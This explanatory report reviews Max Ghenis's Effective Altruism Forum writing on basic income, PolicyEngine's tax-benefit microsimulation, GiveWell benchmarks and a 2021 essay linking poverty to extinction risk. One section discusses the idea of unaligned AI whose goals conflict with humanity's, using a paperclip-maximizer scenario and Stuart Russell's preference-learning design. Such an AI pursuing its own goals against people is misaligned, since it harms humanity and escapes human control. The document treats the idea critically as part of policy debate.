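# Max Ghenis's Effective Altruism Forum writing on basic income and economic policy

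## Max Ghenis, the forum and the terms of the debate

Max Ghenis is an economist in Washington, D.C., and the co-founder and chief executive of PolicyEngine, a nonprofit whose free software estimates how tax and benefit changes would affect a household or a whole country. He has also written occasionally for the Effective Altruism Forum since November 2021. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and acts on what it finds. The forum is its main public discussion site, where members post arguments and readers vote and comment on them. Much of the writing there concerns global health, animal welfare or threats to humanity's survival, but Ghenis has tried to interest readers in tax and benefit policy, and in whether governments should pay everyone a basic income.

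Ghenis worked at Google as a data scientist from 2010 to 2018. He dates his first contact with effective altruism to a 2012 grant from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends unconditional cash to very poor households. He joined Google's internal EA group, and in 2019, after leaving the company, he took the Giving What We Can pledge to give at least 10 percent of his income to effective charities. He donates mainly to GiveDirectly and to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2020 he completed a master's degree in development economics at MIT. By then he had founded the UBI Center, a think tank that does quantitative research on universal basic income, and PolicyEngine grew out of it.

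Ghenis has a stake in the question he puts to the forum. If effective altruists decided to fund research on taxes and benefits, PolicyEngine would be an obvious recipient. He is open about this. In the preface to *Mortality, existential risk, and universal basic income*, Ghenis (2021) invited readers to take up the field and disclosed that he had founded and was leading two nonprofits in it. *GiveCalc* (Ghenis, 2024) launched a tax calculator for donors and closed with a request for donations to PolicyEngine. The 2021 disclaimer does not mention that Ghenis was then leading a local chapter of Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for a fee on carbon emissions paid out to the public as dividends, a policy the essay recommends at some length. His forum profile does mention the group. These interests don't refute his arguments, but they are a good reason to prefer outside estimates to his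 own wherever both exist.

### PolicyEngine and microsimulation

Ghenis founded PolicyEngine with Nikhil Woodruff. It is a registered charity in the United States and the United Kingdom, its code is public, and its models cover those two countries as well as Canada and Nigeria. Users can change a rule, such as a tax rate or the size of a child benefit, and see the result for their own household or for the population. In *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation*, a project page, the Nuffield Foundation, one of PolicyEngine's British funders, reports that people inside government and think tanks across the political spectrum use the tools. The foundation's new grant pays for work such as comparing England's 313 separate schemes for reducing council tax (the local property tax) and estimating how each national budget affects households in each of the UK's 650 constituencies.

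All of this relies on microsimulation, which economists in finance ministries have used for decades. A commenter on the forum thread *Project proposal looking for feedback* summarized PolicyEngine's version as running tax and benefit calculations on representative survey data.

1. Take a survey of real households that records their earnings, rents, children and so on. Each household carries a weight, the number of similar households in the country that it stands for.
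2. Apply the current tax and benefit rules to each household and work out its net income.
3. Change the rules and work out every net income again.
4. Multiply each household's gain or loss by its weight, and add up.

Suppose a government is considering an extra £600 a year for every child. One household in the survey has two children, a net income of £24,000 and a weight of 3,000. The reform raises its income to £25,200 and adds £1,200 × 3,000, or £3.6 million, to the cost of the policy. If the poverty line for such a family is £24,500, the model counts 3,000 households as leaving poverty. Repeating this for every household in the survey gives the national cost and the change in the poverty rate.

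Step 3 takes most of the labor, though it looks trivial. If another program counts the new payment as income, that program will pay out less, and only a model that contains both sets of rules will include this effect. The model can also calculate a household's marginal tax rate, the share of an extra dollar of earnings that it loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits, by adding a dollar to its earnings and running the rules again. PolicyEngine once used this method to estimate that a British carbon tax of £100 a ton, with all the revenue paid back as an equal dividend, would leave two-thirds of residents better off and cut the poverty rate by 7 percent. Any errors in the survey carry over into such estimates. In its simplest form, the method also assumes that people don't change how much they work or how much gas they burn when the rules change.

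### Basic income and means-testing

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every member of society, large enough to meet basic needs. Real programs usually fail to meet one part of this definition. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, but the $1,000 to $3,000 is too little to live on. Finland ran an experiment with unconditional payments in 2017, but only for people already on unemployment benefits. GiveDirectly has come closest. In 2017 it began a trial in rural Kenya, promising every adult in the chosen villages about $22 a month for up to 12 years. No government had adopted a full UBI when Ghenis wrote the essay, which first appeared as a book chapter in 2020.

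The usual alternative is means-testing, which limits a benefit to people below some income and usually withdraws it as their income rises. Benefits from SNAP, the American food stamp program, fall by about 30 cents for each extra dollar a household earns, which affects the household like a 30 percent tax. A family in two such programs can lose 60 cents of each extra dollar before paying any income tax. If a benefit ends abruptly at an income limit, a raise can leave the family poorer, which economists call a welfare cliff.

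Means-testing lets a program give more to each poor person from the same budget. A budget of $10 billion gives $1,000 each to 10 million poor people, or $100 each to 100 million people of every income. Ghenis accepts this, writing that spreading existing social assistance budgets over everyone would increase poverty and that a universal system needs higher taxes. Some of the extra cost is nominal, since a well-off person who receives $1,000 and pays $1,000 more in tax ends up with the same amount of money. But the new taxes also raise marginal tax rates, so a UBI replaces a steep disincentive to earn that falls on poor people in particular with a smaller one that falls on nearly everybody. Whether that is a good trade depends on the empirical questions of how people at different incomes respond to taxes and how many poor people a means-tested program misses.

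### Cause areas and the GiveWell benchmark

Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a broad problem they might work on or fund, and they usually judge one by its scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already gets, on the theory that the first million dollars achieves more than the thousandth. Tractability is how much progress additional effort would make. Tax and benefit policy easily passes the test of scale, since it moves a large part of every rich country's income. It has more trouble with neglectedness, because finance ministries, universities and lobbyists have long worked on it. In the preface to his essay, Ghenis described only particular angles, such as better software, as neglected.

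A candidate must also compete with the programs donors can already fund. To judge those, the forum relies on GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, mostly in global health, and recommends grants accordingly. It uses cash as a common unit for comparing programs such as malaria nets and vitamin capsules. GiveWell (2026) measures each program against giving money to people in poverty in low-income countries, so a program at "10x" does ten times as much good as cash with the same sum. Cash is a natural minimum standard because donors can nearly always give it and recipients can spend it on whatever they lack. A charity that does less good per dollar than cash therefore needs to justify its funding.

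Until November 2025, GiveWell used GiveDirectly's main program as its benchmark for cost-effectiveness, so "5x cash" on the forum meant five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. GiveWell then concluded from new research that the program was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. It kept the benchmark at about the same value but stopped tying it to GiveDirectly. The benchmark is now the cost of doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day (in 2017 dollars, adjusted for local prices). GiveWell counts that doubling as one unit of value and sets the benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar, or roughly $330 per doubling. The old method gave nearly the same figure, so older multiples remain comparable. The benchmark excludes any effect of cash on health, deaths or the wider community.

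When Ghenis refers to cash in his 2021 and 2022 posts, he means GiveDirectly as GiveWell rated it at the time. In 2026, he puts GiveDirectly at three to four times the benchmark. Even that higher rating is below the 6x that GiveWell has asked of grants since May 2026. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures extremely rough.

### The forum record

Ghenis has not written much on the forum. The record below covers his writing there up to July 2026, except short replies, and includes points (the forum's tally of readers' votes) where available.

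- **November 2021.** In an open thread for newcomers, Ghenis introduces himself and mentions that he is working on a post about tax and benefit policy as a cause area.
- **30 November 2021.** He posts the essay, which argues that reducing poverty would lower both mortality and the risk of human extinction. It stood at 14 points and five comments.
- **December 2022.** In a comment written for a hackathon, *How many consumption-doublings does a policy reform generate?*, he proposes scoring tax reforms in a unit close to GiveWell's.
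- **2024.** He replies at length to a post on poverty in the United States by Laura Keen, a manager at GiveDirectly, and corrects several of its statistics.
- **3 December 2024.** He launches GiveCalc, which works out what a donation costs after tax. 55 points.
- **December 2025.** An updated GiveCalc covers the United Kingdom as well. 22 points.
- **Early 2026.** In *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model*, he rebuilds GiveWell's charity models as a web page with adjustable assumptions. 80 points.
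- **12 July 2026.** Ghenis (2026), in *MacKenzie Scott's $26 billion, in QALYs*, estimates how much health one philanthropist's giving has bought. 13 points.

*MacKenzie Scott's $26 billion in QALYs*, posted in July 2026, is only loosely related to basic income, but it shows how Ghenis works in public. Scott has given away about $26 billion since 2019, most of it to American causes such as education, equity and economic mobility. Ghenis converted the total into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The AI model Claude drafted the judgment calls, including how far to trust each kind of evidence, and Ghenis reviewed them. His first estimate was about 70,000 QALYs. Within a day, a reader pointed out that his calculation used American costs for every health grant, including grants to charities that fight malaria in Africa. The corrected estimate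 is about 202,000 QALYs, most of which come from the roughly 5 percent of the money that pays for health work abroad. Ghenis also estimated that cash to very poor households, counting only the child deaths it prevents, would buy roughly 20 to 40 times as much health per dollar as Scott's portfolio does. He put the multiple below that range if all of her money were given as cash.

A commenter who works in global health objected that there is no credible evidence on how the largest categories of Scott's giving affect health, so the low number for them reflects a gap in the research. Ghenis's own figures partly support this, since the 202,000 falls to about 9,000 if the model counts only evidence from randomized trials. Another reader replied that every cost-effectiveness analysis, including GiveWell's, does precise arithmetic on guesses.

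Readers have favored the tools over the policy argument. The GiveWell replication received almost six times as many points as the essay, and the first GiveCalc post received about four times as many. Votes are a poor guide to whether an argument is right, and a calculator is easier to like than a 22-minute essay. Still, the two best-received posts both help people who already donate to do it better, and Ghenis doesn't ask them to take up a new cause in either post.

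These posts don't include the full case for that cause, which Ghenis announced in the open thread. In the essay's preface, he said he hoped to give the subject a "Scoutier" treatment later, forum slang for one that tries to find out whether a claim is true rather than defend it. Four years later, in mid-November 2025, his list of posts had two entries, the essay and GiveCalc, and he has since added only calculators and models. Readers have to piece together his argument for why the cause deserves the forum's attention from the essay, its short preface and a few comments.

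## The 2021 essay: would less poverty lower the risk of human extinction?

Ghenis was writing the essay in September 2020, for a book series about death, as the worldwide toll from Covid-19 reached one million. It combines two arguments that effective altruists usually keep separate, that poverty kills people today and that it makes humanity more likely to destroy itself. He concedes that poverty is not an existential risk and is not directly linked to any likely one. He proposes a political link instead. Poor people tend to be less patient and less trusting, which makes them less likely as voters to support caution and international cooperation. Without enough of both, he argues, the world handles dangerous technology badly.

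Ghenis takes his estimate of the danger from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6. Ord intended such figures only to give the right order of magnitude. If they are anywhere near right, even a tiny effect of poverty on the risk would matter. For example, lowering a 1-in-6 risk by a hundredth of itself removes about 0.17 percentage points, which would save about 13 million lives on average if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive. Ghenis tries to establish only that ending poverty would lower the risk, and doesn't estimate by how much.

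### Cash and child deaths

The claim that poverty shortens lives has by far the best support. Ghenis first runs his own regressions on World Bank data for 2016, which associate a one-point lower rate of extreme poverty with 0.30 more years of life expectancy and infant mortality 0.75 percentage points lower. The infant mortality figure can't be right as printed. It would imply that a 40-point drop in extreme poverty goes with a 30-point drop in infant mortality, when only about 3 percent of the world's babies were dying in their first year. The World Bank publishes deaths per 1,000 births, so he almost certainly meant 0.75 deaths per 1,000, a tenth of the printed effect. Even with that correction, the correlations can't separate the effect of money from that of better hospitals or governments, and he turns to cash programs for evidence of cause and effect.

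In a randomized trial in Rwanda, households with poor or underweight children, or with pregnant or nursing women, received $500 once. Their child mortality was 70 percent lower than in the control group. That figure comes from 2 deaths among recipients and 13 in a larger control group, and Ghenis warns about the small sample. With two more deaths among recipients, the reduction would have been 40 percent. The result just passed the usual test of statistical significance, but when researchers test many outcomes, some will pass by chance. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Rwandan result is not significant after a correction for this.

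Mexico introduced its Progresa payments in some areas before others, which let researchers compare similar households with and without them. Infant mortality was 17 percent lower among rural recipients, though deaths in the first 28 days did not change significantly. Brazil's Bolsa Família cut child mortality by 6 to 17 percent, depending on how much of a municipality the program covered. Both estimates are based on more than a few deaths. But both programs attached conditions to the money, such as sending children to school or having them vaccinated, so some of the effect may come from those conditions, which a basic income doesn't have.

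The study with the longest follow-up in the essay examined the Mothers' Pension, an American program that began in 1911 and paid mothers 12 to 25 percent of family income for about three years. Sons of recipients lived one year longer than sons of mothers whom officials accepted and then rejected. The researchers attributed 75 to 95 percent of the gain to the boys' better education and higher incomes later on. Officials did not reject mothers at random, so the two groups of families may have differed in other ways.

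Much stronger evidence came after Ghenis wrote. GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to each of some 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya, mostly between 2015 and 2017, in three payments spread over eight months. The total was about 75 percent of such a household's annual spending. Walker and colleagues then took a census of more than 100,000 births in the area. Infant deaths had fallen by 48 percent, or over 19 per 1,000 births, and deaths before age five by 45 percent. Both results remain statistically significant after the correction that makes the Rwandan result insignificant.

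The researchers also have a good idea why mortality fell. Women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week in the last three months of pregnancy and the first three months after birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45 percent. Mortality fell most in households where the pregnancy had begun before anyone knew the money was coming. That makes it less likely that the fall came from a change in who was having children, which was a concern because births also rose for a while.

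The effect vanished if a household's last payment came before the third trimester, so timing matters for basic income. A permanent monthly income would always reach a mother in time, while a lump sum does so only by luck, but the monthly payments would be smaller. GiveDirectly's basic income trial paid $22 a month per adult, which would give a couple $264 over the six months around a birth. The two larger payments in the lump-sum program were $460 each. It is unclear whether the smaller payments would save as many babies. Cash is also an expensive way to save a life. GiveDirectly accepts that its programs will always cost more per life saved than the health programs it compares them with, and Ghenis says much the same in the essay.

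### Patience, trust and cooperation

These deaths have no bearing on extinction, so Ghenis's argument depends on poverty changing how people think about the future and about foreigners. His evidence for this is mostly correlational. A survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries found that richer people are more patient, meaning more willing to wait for a larger payment. Ghenis acknowledges that patient people may earn more because they are patient. He replies that childhood largely fixes a person's patience, since 15-year-olds born into poorer families, or to less educated mothers, are more impulsive. This is also a correlation. If childhood fixes patience, cash won't make today's voters more patient, and the benefit would arrive a generation later.

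Two papers from 2020 come closer to showing cause and effect, but they conflict. Both study households that spend everything they earn. In the United States, researchers attributed this to differences in what people want rather than to impatience. In Bangladesh, a randomized program gave poor households valuable assets, which let them stop living hand to mouth, and Ghenis infers that the gift must have made them more patient. But the gift could have helped without making them more patient, because a family that can't afford livestock may be stuck in badly paid work however patient it is, and a gift of livestock removes that obstacle. Waiting a month for one's own money is also different from caring about people who will live in 10,000 years.

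Ghenis found few direct studies of international cooperation, so he uses views on immigration and trade, along with trust in other people, as stand-ins. High-income Americans are about 10 percentage points likelier than low-income ones to call the effects of trade mostly positive. Richer Australians are less isolationist. In Switzerland, though, hostility to immigrants is highest at both ends of the income scale. In a British experiment, researchers reminded randomly chosen respondents that a child benefit also helps immigrants. Support for the benefit dropped in every group, but about three times as far among people without a high school degree as among university graduates. The experiment randomized only the reminder, not income or schooling, so the gap between the groups is still a correlation.

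Finland's experiment randomly assigned people to a basic income or ordinary unemployment benefits, and those on the basic income reported more trust. But ordinary benefits typically require recipients to look for work and report to officials, so the difference may come from not having those requirements rather than from being less poor.

Another mismatch is that the best evidence on cash comes from villages in Africa, whose residents have no vote in the countries that build the most advanced AI. (One of those countries, China, doesn't hold competitive national elections.) If the political channel works, it works mainly by reducing poverty in rich democracies, where Ghenis has much less evidence on the effects of cash. Near the end of the essay, he himself asks whether the taxes behind a basic income would raise mortality or lower trust among the people who pay them, and whether donors would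 have less to give to work on the long-term future. He expects a net gain, because a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but calls this uncertain.

His sections on particular threats are weaker still. On climate, he admits that richer countries emit more carbon per person, and suggests that cash could help mainly by making a carbon tax popular. On pandemics, he cites GiveDirectly's finding that its Kenyan basic income reduced social contact during Covid-19. He also cites a Covid death rate 72 percent higher in poor counties of Illinois and New York than in well-off ones. A disease that ended humanity would have to kill over 2,000 times as many people as Covid was then expected to, and Ghenis accepts that containing it would take different tools.

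### The argument about AI and human preferences

AI is the largest item in Ord's table and makes up well over half of his total. Ghenis's argument about it doesn't depend only on voters. It goes as follows:

1. Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with humanity's, destroys our future within a century at about 1 in 10. The standard illustration is a machine built to make paperclips that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories.
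2. Adding prohibitions one at a time won't make such a machine safe, since it may find the harmful act that nobody thought to forbid.
3. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes instead to build AI whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what these are and learns them from what people do.
4. Companies build much of today's AI to sell goods and advertisements, so it learns about preferences from markets.
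5. People in poverty buy little, so the AI knows less about what they want. When it weighs actions that affect everybody, its picture of what humanity wants is less certain too.
6. Handling uncertainty correctly is difficult, and an AI that fails might remake the world to suit the people who buy things. Bringing everyone into the market by reducing poverty "may be a safer bet".

Ghenis sets aside whether anyone can build an AI to Russell's design, which he calls an engineering question, but much of the danger is that engineers will fail to do so. If a powerful AI doesn't act on human preferences, it makes no difference how accurately it models the preferences of the poor. His argument therefore applies only if engineers have already solved the hardest part of the problem, and reducing poverty could then lower only the risk that remains.

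The premise about market data holds up less well now. Shopping sites and advertising networks still learn from purchases and clicks, but the leading general-purpose systems are language models, which learn mainly from text and code and then from human ratings and automatically graded tasks. As far as is known, purchase records play little part in their training. A similar worry could apply to text, since people in extreme poverty write very little of what is online. Cash would do less to change that, because literacy, internet access and speaking a widely used language also matter.

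Even where AI does learn from purchases, thin records are less of a problem than Ghenis suggests. A system can estimate what a large group wants on average without knowing each member well. If its errors about individuals are independent, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so for 100 million people it is 10,000 times smaller than for one. An error that applies to the whole group doesn't shrink this way. A model that assumes purchases fully reflect what people want will wrongly infer that poor families don't want medicine they can't afford, and more records of the same kind will only reinforce that conclusion. Ending poverty would correct this, but so would a model that takes people's budgets into account, at a far lower cost.

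Ghenis also concedes that an AI that fully recognized how little it knew about poorer people might not pose an existential threat, which deprives the argument of most of its force. In Russell's design, an uncertain machine asks first or leaves things alone, so missing data should make it more cautious. The danger requires an AI that is confident despite its ignorance, and that design flaw would mislead it about everyone it had little data on. Those people include the not yet born, who are the main reason to worry about extinction and who buy nothing under any income policy.

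### Two replies and a bolder version

A commenter who described themselves as very pro-UBI thought a global UBI was unlikely to significantly reduce the risk from unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at nearly any intellectual task). They suggested that lifting people out of poverty might add talented recruits to the work on such threats. Ghenis replied that less poverty might make societies more patient, trusting and cooperative, and therefore more careful with AGI. It might also widen access to markets, so that AI trained on transactions would better represent humanity. He called both ideas "somewhat speculative". He also pointed out that the recruits might work on AI in general rather than on its safety, which could speed up AI development.

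The commenter has the stronger argument, and Ghenis partly agrees. In the same reply, he called the direct evidence for poverty as a long-term concern sparse, but thought the case for basic income as a remedy for poverty was pretty strong. A reader can accept that basic income reduces poverty without accepting any of the claims about extinction. The essay says that money meant to prevent an existential catastrophe may do the most good in research on specific threats, such as AI safety.

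Michael Simm later made a bolder case on the forum in *Should UBI be a top priority for longtermism?* Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. Simm, whose organization was planning guaranteed-income trials, argued that a universal income could help end conflict over resources and would spread power so widely that nobody could easily enslave humanity. But he too stopped short of proposing to move significant resources out of AI or biological research.

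One reader objected that any policy can look very important if its supporter assumes that it solves a major problem outright, ignores the costs and lets the benefits run for ages. Simm's original sum contained no costs, and he added some after this exchange. The revised version uses WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year:

- **Gain:** 165 million Americans who lack $400 in cash for an emergency × 0.2 = 33 million WELLBYs a year.
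- **Loss:** 115 million Americans in households with incomes over $100,000 × 0.05 = about 6 million.
- **Net:** 27 million.

Simm says he made up the 0.2 and the 0.05. The headcount is just as doubtful, because he applies the 0.2, which is meant to be the harm of living in poverty, to half the country. In a comment under his own essay, Ghenis gave the American poverty rate as 9.1 percent, or about 30 million people. At 0.2 each, they would gain 6 million WELLBYs, which only cancels the loss to high earners. People somewhat above the poverty line would benefit too, so a fair total would be higher than zero, but most of the 27 million comes from counting them all as poor. The sum covers one year in one country, and Simm attaches no number to the long-term benefits that are supposed to make UBI a longtermist priority.

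The same reader thought the long view makes UBI look worse. Suppose people can one day upload their minds to computers and copy them. If every copy is entitled to a basic income, and the income exceeds the cost of running a copy, the surplus pays for another copy, which also receives an income. The population then grows exponentially, but the resources to support it do not. Simm agreed that UBI would not survive this, but thought money might not either. The reader answered that electricity and computer chips would still be scarce and would still need prices. Giving uploaded minds fewer rights than other people could avoid the problem, but the reader thought this could be quite unfair. The problem is real, but it applies to any entitlement that everyone receives equally, including the vote, and it is no reason to oppose a basic income before such minds exist.

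### AI as an economic shock

The more familiar argument linking AI to basic income is that machines will take people's jobs, so people will need another source of income. Ghenis doesn't make this argument in the essay, but other forum users have discussed it. The EA Forum's *Universal basic income* topic page includes a post titled *UBI isn't designed for technological unemployment*.

PolicyEngine turned to AI's economic effects in October 2025. Its *AI and Distributional Policy Research* (2025) proposes starting from a shock that AI might cause, applying different policies to it, and comparing how income, consumption and wealth end up distributed. The policies are current policy, a UBI, a larger safety net, taxes on capital and mixtures of these. A microsimulation would model the shock by changing the incomes in the survey before applying the tax and benefit rules. Suppose a worker's pay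 drops from $60,000 to $40,000. Under current rules, lower taxes and new benefits might replace $7,000 of the loss. Running the same household through a UBI, along with the taxes that pay for it, would show whether the family does better or worse than under current rules.

PolicyEngine does not try to forecast the shock or recommend a policy. That is sensible for an organization that specializes in tax rules, but it means every result depends on the assumed scenario. Household surveys also record the investment income of very rich people poorly. This is a serious gap if AI moves income from workers to owners, unless the modelers fill it from tax records.

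As of February 2026, PolicyEngine's public description of the project listed research questions, policy options, technical requirements and organizations that might support the work, but contained no results. PolicyEngine has since published other kinds of work. In September, Ahmadi and Volk (2026) presented its general microsimulation software in a journal article, *policyengine*. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately AI models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led the 46 models in the September 30 ranking, with an exact-match score of 95.0 percent. PolicyEngine's own software supplies the reference answers, so a model would lose points for answering correctly where the software is wrong.

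In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine AI scenarios with different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. For each, they assess the effect on federal debt and the possible responses, from support for laid-off workers to changes in how capital is taxed and owned. PolicyEngine could model scenarios like these to estimate which households would gain or lose under each response.

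## The case for changing tax and benefit policy, and the exchange over US poverty

The last part of the 2021 essay covers everyday faults in antipoverty programs, and its argument doesn't depend on a link between poverty and extinction. Ghenis argues that governments should give people cash instead of goods and vouchers, and should give it to everyone. The case for giving it to everyone is harder to establish, but he can cite randomized trials in favor of cash. In Rwanda, researchers compared two American aid programs, one for child nutrition and one for job training, with cash of the same value, and the cash did as well or better on nearly every relevant outcome.

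### Universal or targeted benefits

Ghenis's main complaint about means-testing is that when families are in several programs at once, the rates at which they lose benefits as they earn more add up. By the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, some single parents in 2016 stood to lose more than 80 percent of any additional earnings to federal taxes and reduced benefits. For example, a mother of two who earns an extra dollar might lose 30 cents from food stamps, 30 cents from a rent subsidy and 21 cents from the earned income tax credit, a wage supplement that shrinks as pay rises. She would keep 19 cents, before payroll tax and childcare.

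Means-tested programs also miss many poor people. Ghenis writes that one in four poor Americans gets no support from any antipoverty program. A study of 42 schemes in 25 low- and middle-income countries found that universal or nearly universal schemes reached at least 80 percent of intended recipients, while means-tested ones often reached half or less. Paperwork is one likely reason. In Britain, half of single parents on tax credits had more than a dozen changes of circumstance a year.

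But a targeted program can miss half the poor and still give poor people more in total than a universal program with the same budget. In the earlier example, the budget is $10 billion and 10 million of the country's 100 million people are poor. If a means-tested program misses half the poor and leaks half its money to people who aren't poor, poor people still get $5 billion, an average of $500 across all 10 million. An equal split among everyone gives each of them $100. The means-tested program leaves 5 million poor people with nothing, and they may be the worst off. Even so, a universal payment would need five times the budget to match the $500 average, which is why Ghenis accepts that a UBI requires higher taxes.

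Andrew Yang, a candidate for president in 2020, proposed giving every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded mainly by a 10 percent value added tax (a tax on consumption). Ghenis estimated that Yang's full plan would cut inequality by 15 percent but wouldn't pay for itself. A version that did would pay $471 a month and cut inequality by 9 percent. That is $5,652 a year, less than half the federal poverty line for someone living alone, and well short of what a person needs to cover the basics. Ghenis looks to northern Europe as a model. The United States collects 24 percent of GDP in taxes, compared with 34 percent in the average rich country, and Germany and Finland reduce inequality about twice as much as the United States does.

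His point about administration is weaker. He notes that even the largest federal programs spend about 10 cents of each dollar on administration, but by his own figures the earned income tax credit, which is means-tested, spends 1 cent. The saving comes from running a benefit through the tax system, though a worker whose pay drops in January may then wait 15 months for a bigger credit.

A forum commenter raised the more basic objection that effective altruists are always triaging, so they should put money where one more dollar goes furthest, which usually rules out giving it to everybody. Ghenis agrees about donors, writing that effective altruists "could do better than funding UBI programs in rich countries", and he addresses his case for UBI to governments. In very poor places, giving money to everybody mostly stops conflicting with putting it where it goes furthest. According to GiveWell's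 *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), GiveDirectly used to pay only households with thatched roofs, a rough test of poverty. Since 2017 it has moved to offering cash to every household in villages where it expects more than 80 percent of residents to be extremely poor. Sorting the households there would take work and exclude few people.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

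Even if donors shouldn't pay for a basic income in rich countries, they could pay for work that changes government policy. Ghenis assessed this idea by effective altruism's usual criteria of scale, neglectedness and tractability in the essay's preface and in a comment below it. The scale is large because rich countries collect about a third of GDP in taxes and pay out a third of that, or roughly 11 percent of GDP, as cash benefits. He concedes that tax policy in general is "not at all neglected", but thinks technology for analyzing taxes and benefits together is neglected. This is plausible, because a marginal rate of 80 percent only shows up when a model adds all the programs together.

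Ghenis is less consistent about tractability. The preface is hopeful and cites PolicyEngine's early traction with British policymakers. In the comment, he rates tractability "probably medium-low", because people dislike taxes and substantially improving benefits realistically requires tax reform. These views are compatible if the preface is about getting officials to use a calculator and the comment is about getting a legislature to pass a law. But in that case he is applying the tests to different things, scale to the whole tax system and neglectedness to the software. A donor to PolicyEngine is funding only the difference that better software makes to the laws that pass, which Ghenis does not estimate.

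The foundation Open Philanthropy has funded advocacy in the United States for years. *Economic policy in poor countries*, a forum post, explains the "100x bar" it set for itself. The average American consumes about 100 times as much as someone who receives cash from GiveDirectly. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to how much a person already has, advocacy must raise average Americans' incomes by $100 per dollar spent to do as much good as GiveDirectly. To match charities ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, it must raise those incomes by $1,000 per dollar spent. Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger judged that much of its American policy work probably cleared the first bar, but relatively little cleared the second.

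The post then argues that if advocacy can be this cost-effective in California, it should be far more so in Kenya, where an extra dollar of income matters more. An economist who has run randomized trials replied that the chance of success there might be very small. A donor can buy bed nets but can't cut a country's tariffs, and most poor countries have fewer people and less stable governments than the United States. The post's author was over 95 percent confident that four person-years of searching would turn up something better than GiveWell's top charities. The economist pointed out that several very smart people had already looked and hadn't named one plausible example. The exchange also bears on PolicyEngine, since Ghenis has said that reforms in poorer countries might be more cost-effective.

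### Scoring reforms in consumption-doublings

In *How many consumption-doublings does a policy reform generate?*, Ghenis proposed a way to put reforms and charities on one scale. PolicyEngine would add a chart showing how a reform changes the sum of ln(net income), where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises by the same amount for every equal percentage gain, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 counts as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The calculation would go like this:

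1. Take ln of each person's net income under current rules and again under the reform.
2. Subtract the first from the second, multiply by the person's survey weight, and add up.
3. Divide by ln 2, or about 0.693, which is how much ln rises when income doubles. The result is the number of consumption-doublings per year.
4. Compare it with what GiveDirectly would need to produce as many.

For the last step, Ghenis used the value for GiveDirectly in GiveWell's 2022 spreadsheet, 0.0034 units of value per dollar. He interpreted one unit as an increase of 1 in ln(consumption). One unit then costs 1/0.0034 = $294, and doubling consumption costs $294 × ln 2 = $204.

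Multiplying by ln 2 was probably a mistake, because GiveWell's unit is already a doubling. GiveWell's 2024 report defined the unit that way, and its totals work out to about 0.0033 units per dollar at the old benchmark, close to the number Ghenis used. GiveDirectly (2021), in criticizing GiveWell's weights, also described them in doublings, with a young child's life worth 117. If the unit meant the same thing in 2022, a doubling through GiveDirectly cost $294, and Ghenis understated that cost by about 30 percent.

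He didn't apply the formula to a reform, but a hypothetical one illustrates what it requires. In this example, the government takes $1,000 from someone with a net income of $200,000 and gives it to someone with a net income of $20,000.

- **Gain:** ln(21,000/20,000) = 0.0488
- **Loss:** ln(200,000/199,000) = 0.0050
- **Net:** 0.0438, and 0.0438/0.693 = 0.063 doublings

At $204 per doubling, GiveDirectly could do as much good with about $12.90 as the policy does with $1,000. To match GiveDirectly, advocacy therefore has to move about $78 ($1,000/$12.90) for every dollar it spends. This figure depends heavily on the cost of a doubling.

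| Cost of a doubling through GiveDirectly | Dollars that advocacy must move per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| $204 (Ghenis's figure) | $78 |
| $294 (without the ln 2 step) | $54 |
| $74 to $98 (GiveDirectly at three to four times the old estimate) | $162 to $215 |

The last row reflects GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024). The biggest reason for that increase was the benefit to neighbors, who receive no cash but gain when recipients spend theirs locally. GiveWell had treated this effect as minimal, which GiveDirectly had complained about since 2018. A Kenyan study had found that each dollar of cash generated about $2.50 of economic activity with almost no inflation. GiveWell now puts the benefit to neighbors at 60 to 70 percent of the benefit to recipients, much less than the Kenyan study implies, because four other studies of GiveDirectly found no effect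 on neighbors or a slightly negative one. GiveWell also raised its estimate because cash appears to save children's lives, because recipients outside Kenya are poorer than it had assumed, and because the gains fade more slowly.

Ghenis's calculation includes no benefit to neighbors, so comparing it with the new estimate is unfair to tax reforms, though probably only slightly. GiveWell thinks neighbors benefit partly because whole villages receive large sums at about the same time, and an American tax credit doesn't work that way.

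The formula also breaks down at zero income, where the logarithm is undefined, and gives implausible answers near zero. Someone whose recorded income rises from $1 to $1,000 counts as about ten doublings, even if they are a student living on their parents' money. A modeler has to set a minimum income, and that choice could strongly affect the result. The modeler also needs a rule for families, since $1,000 shared by four people raises consumption for all four. Like any simple microsimulation, the formula leaves out changes in how much people work.

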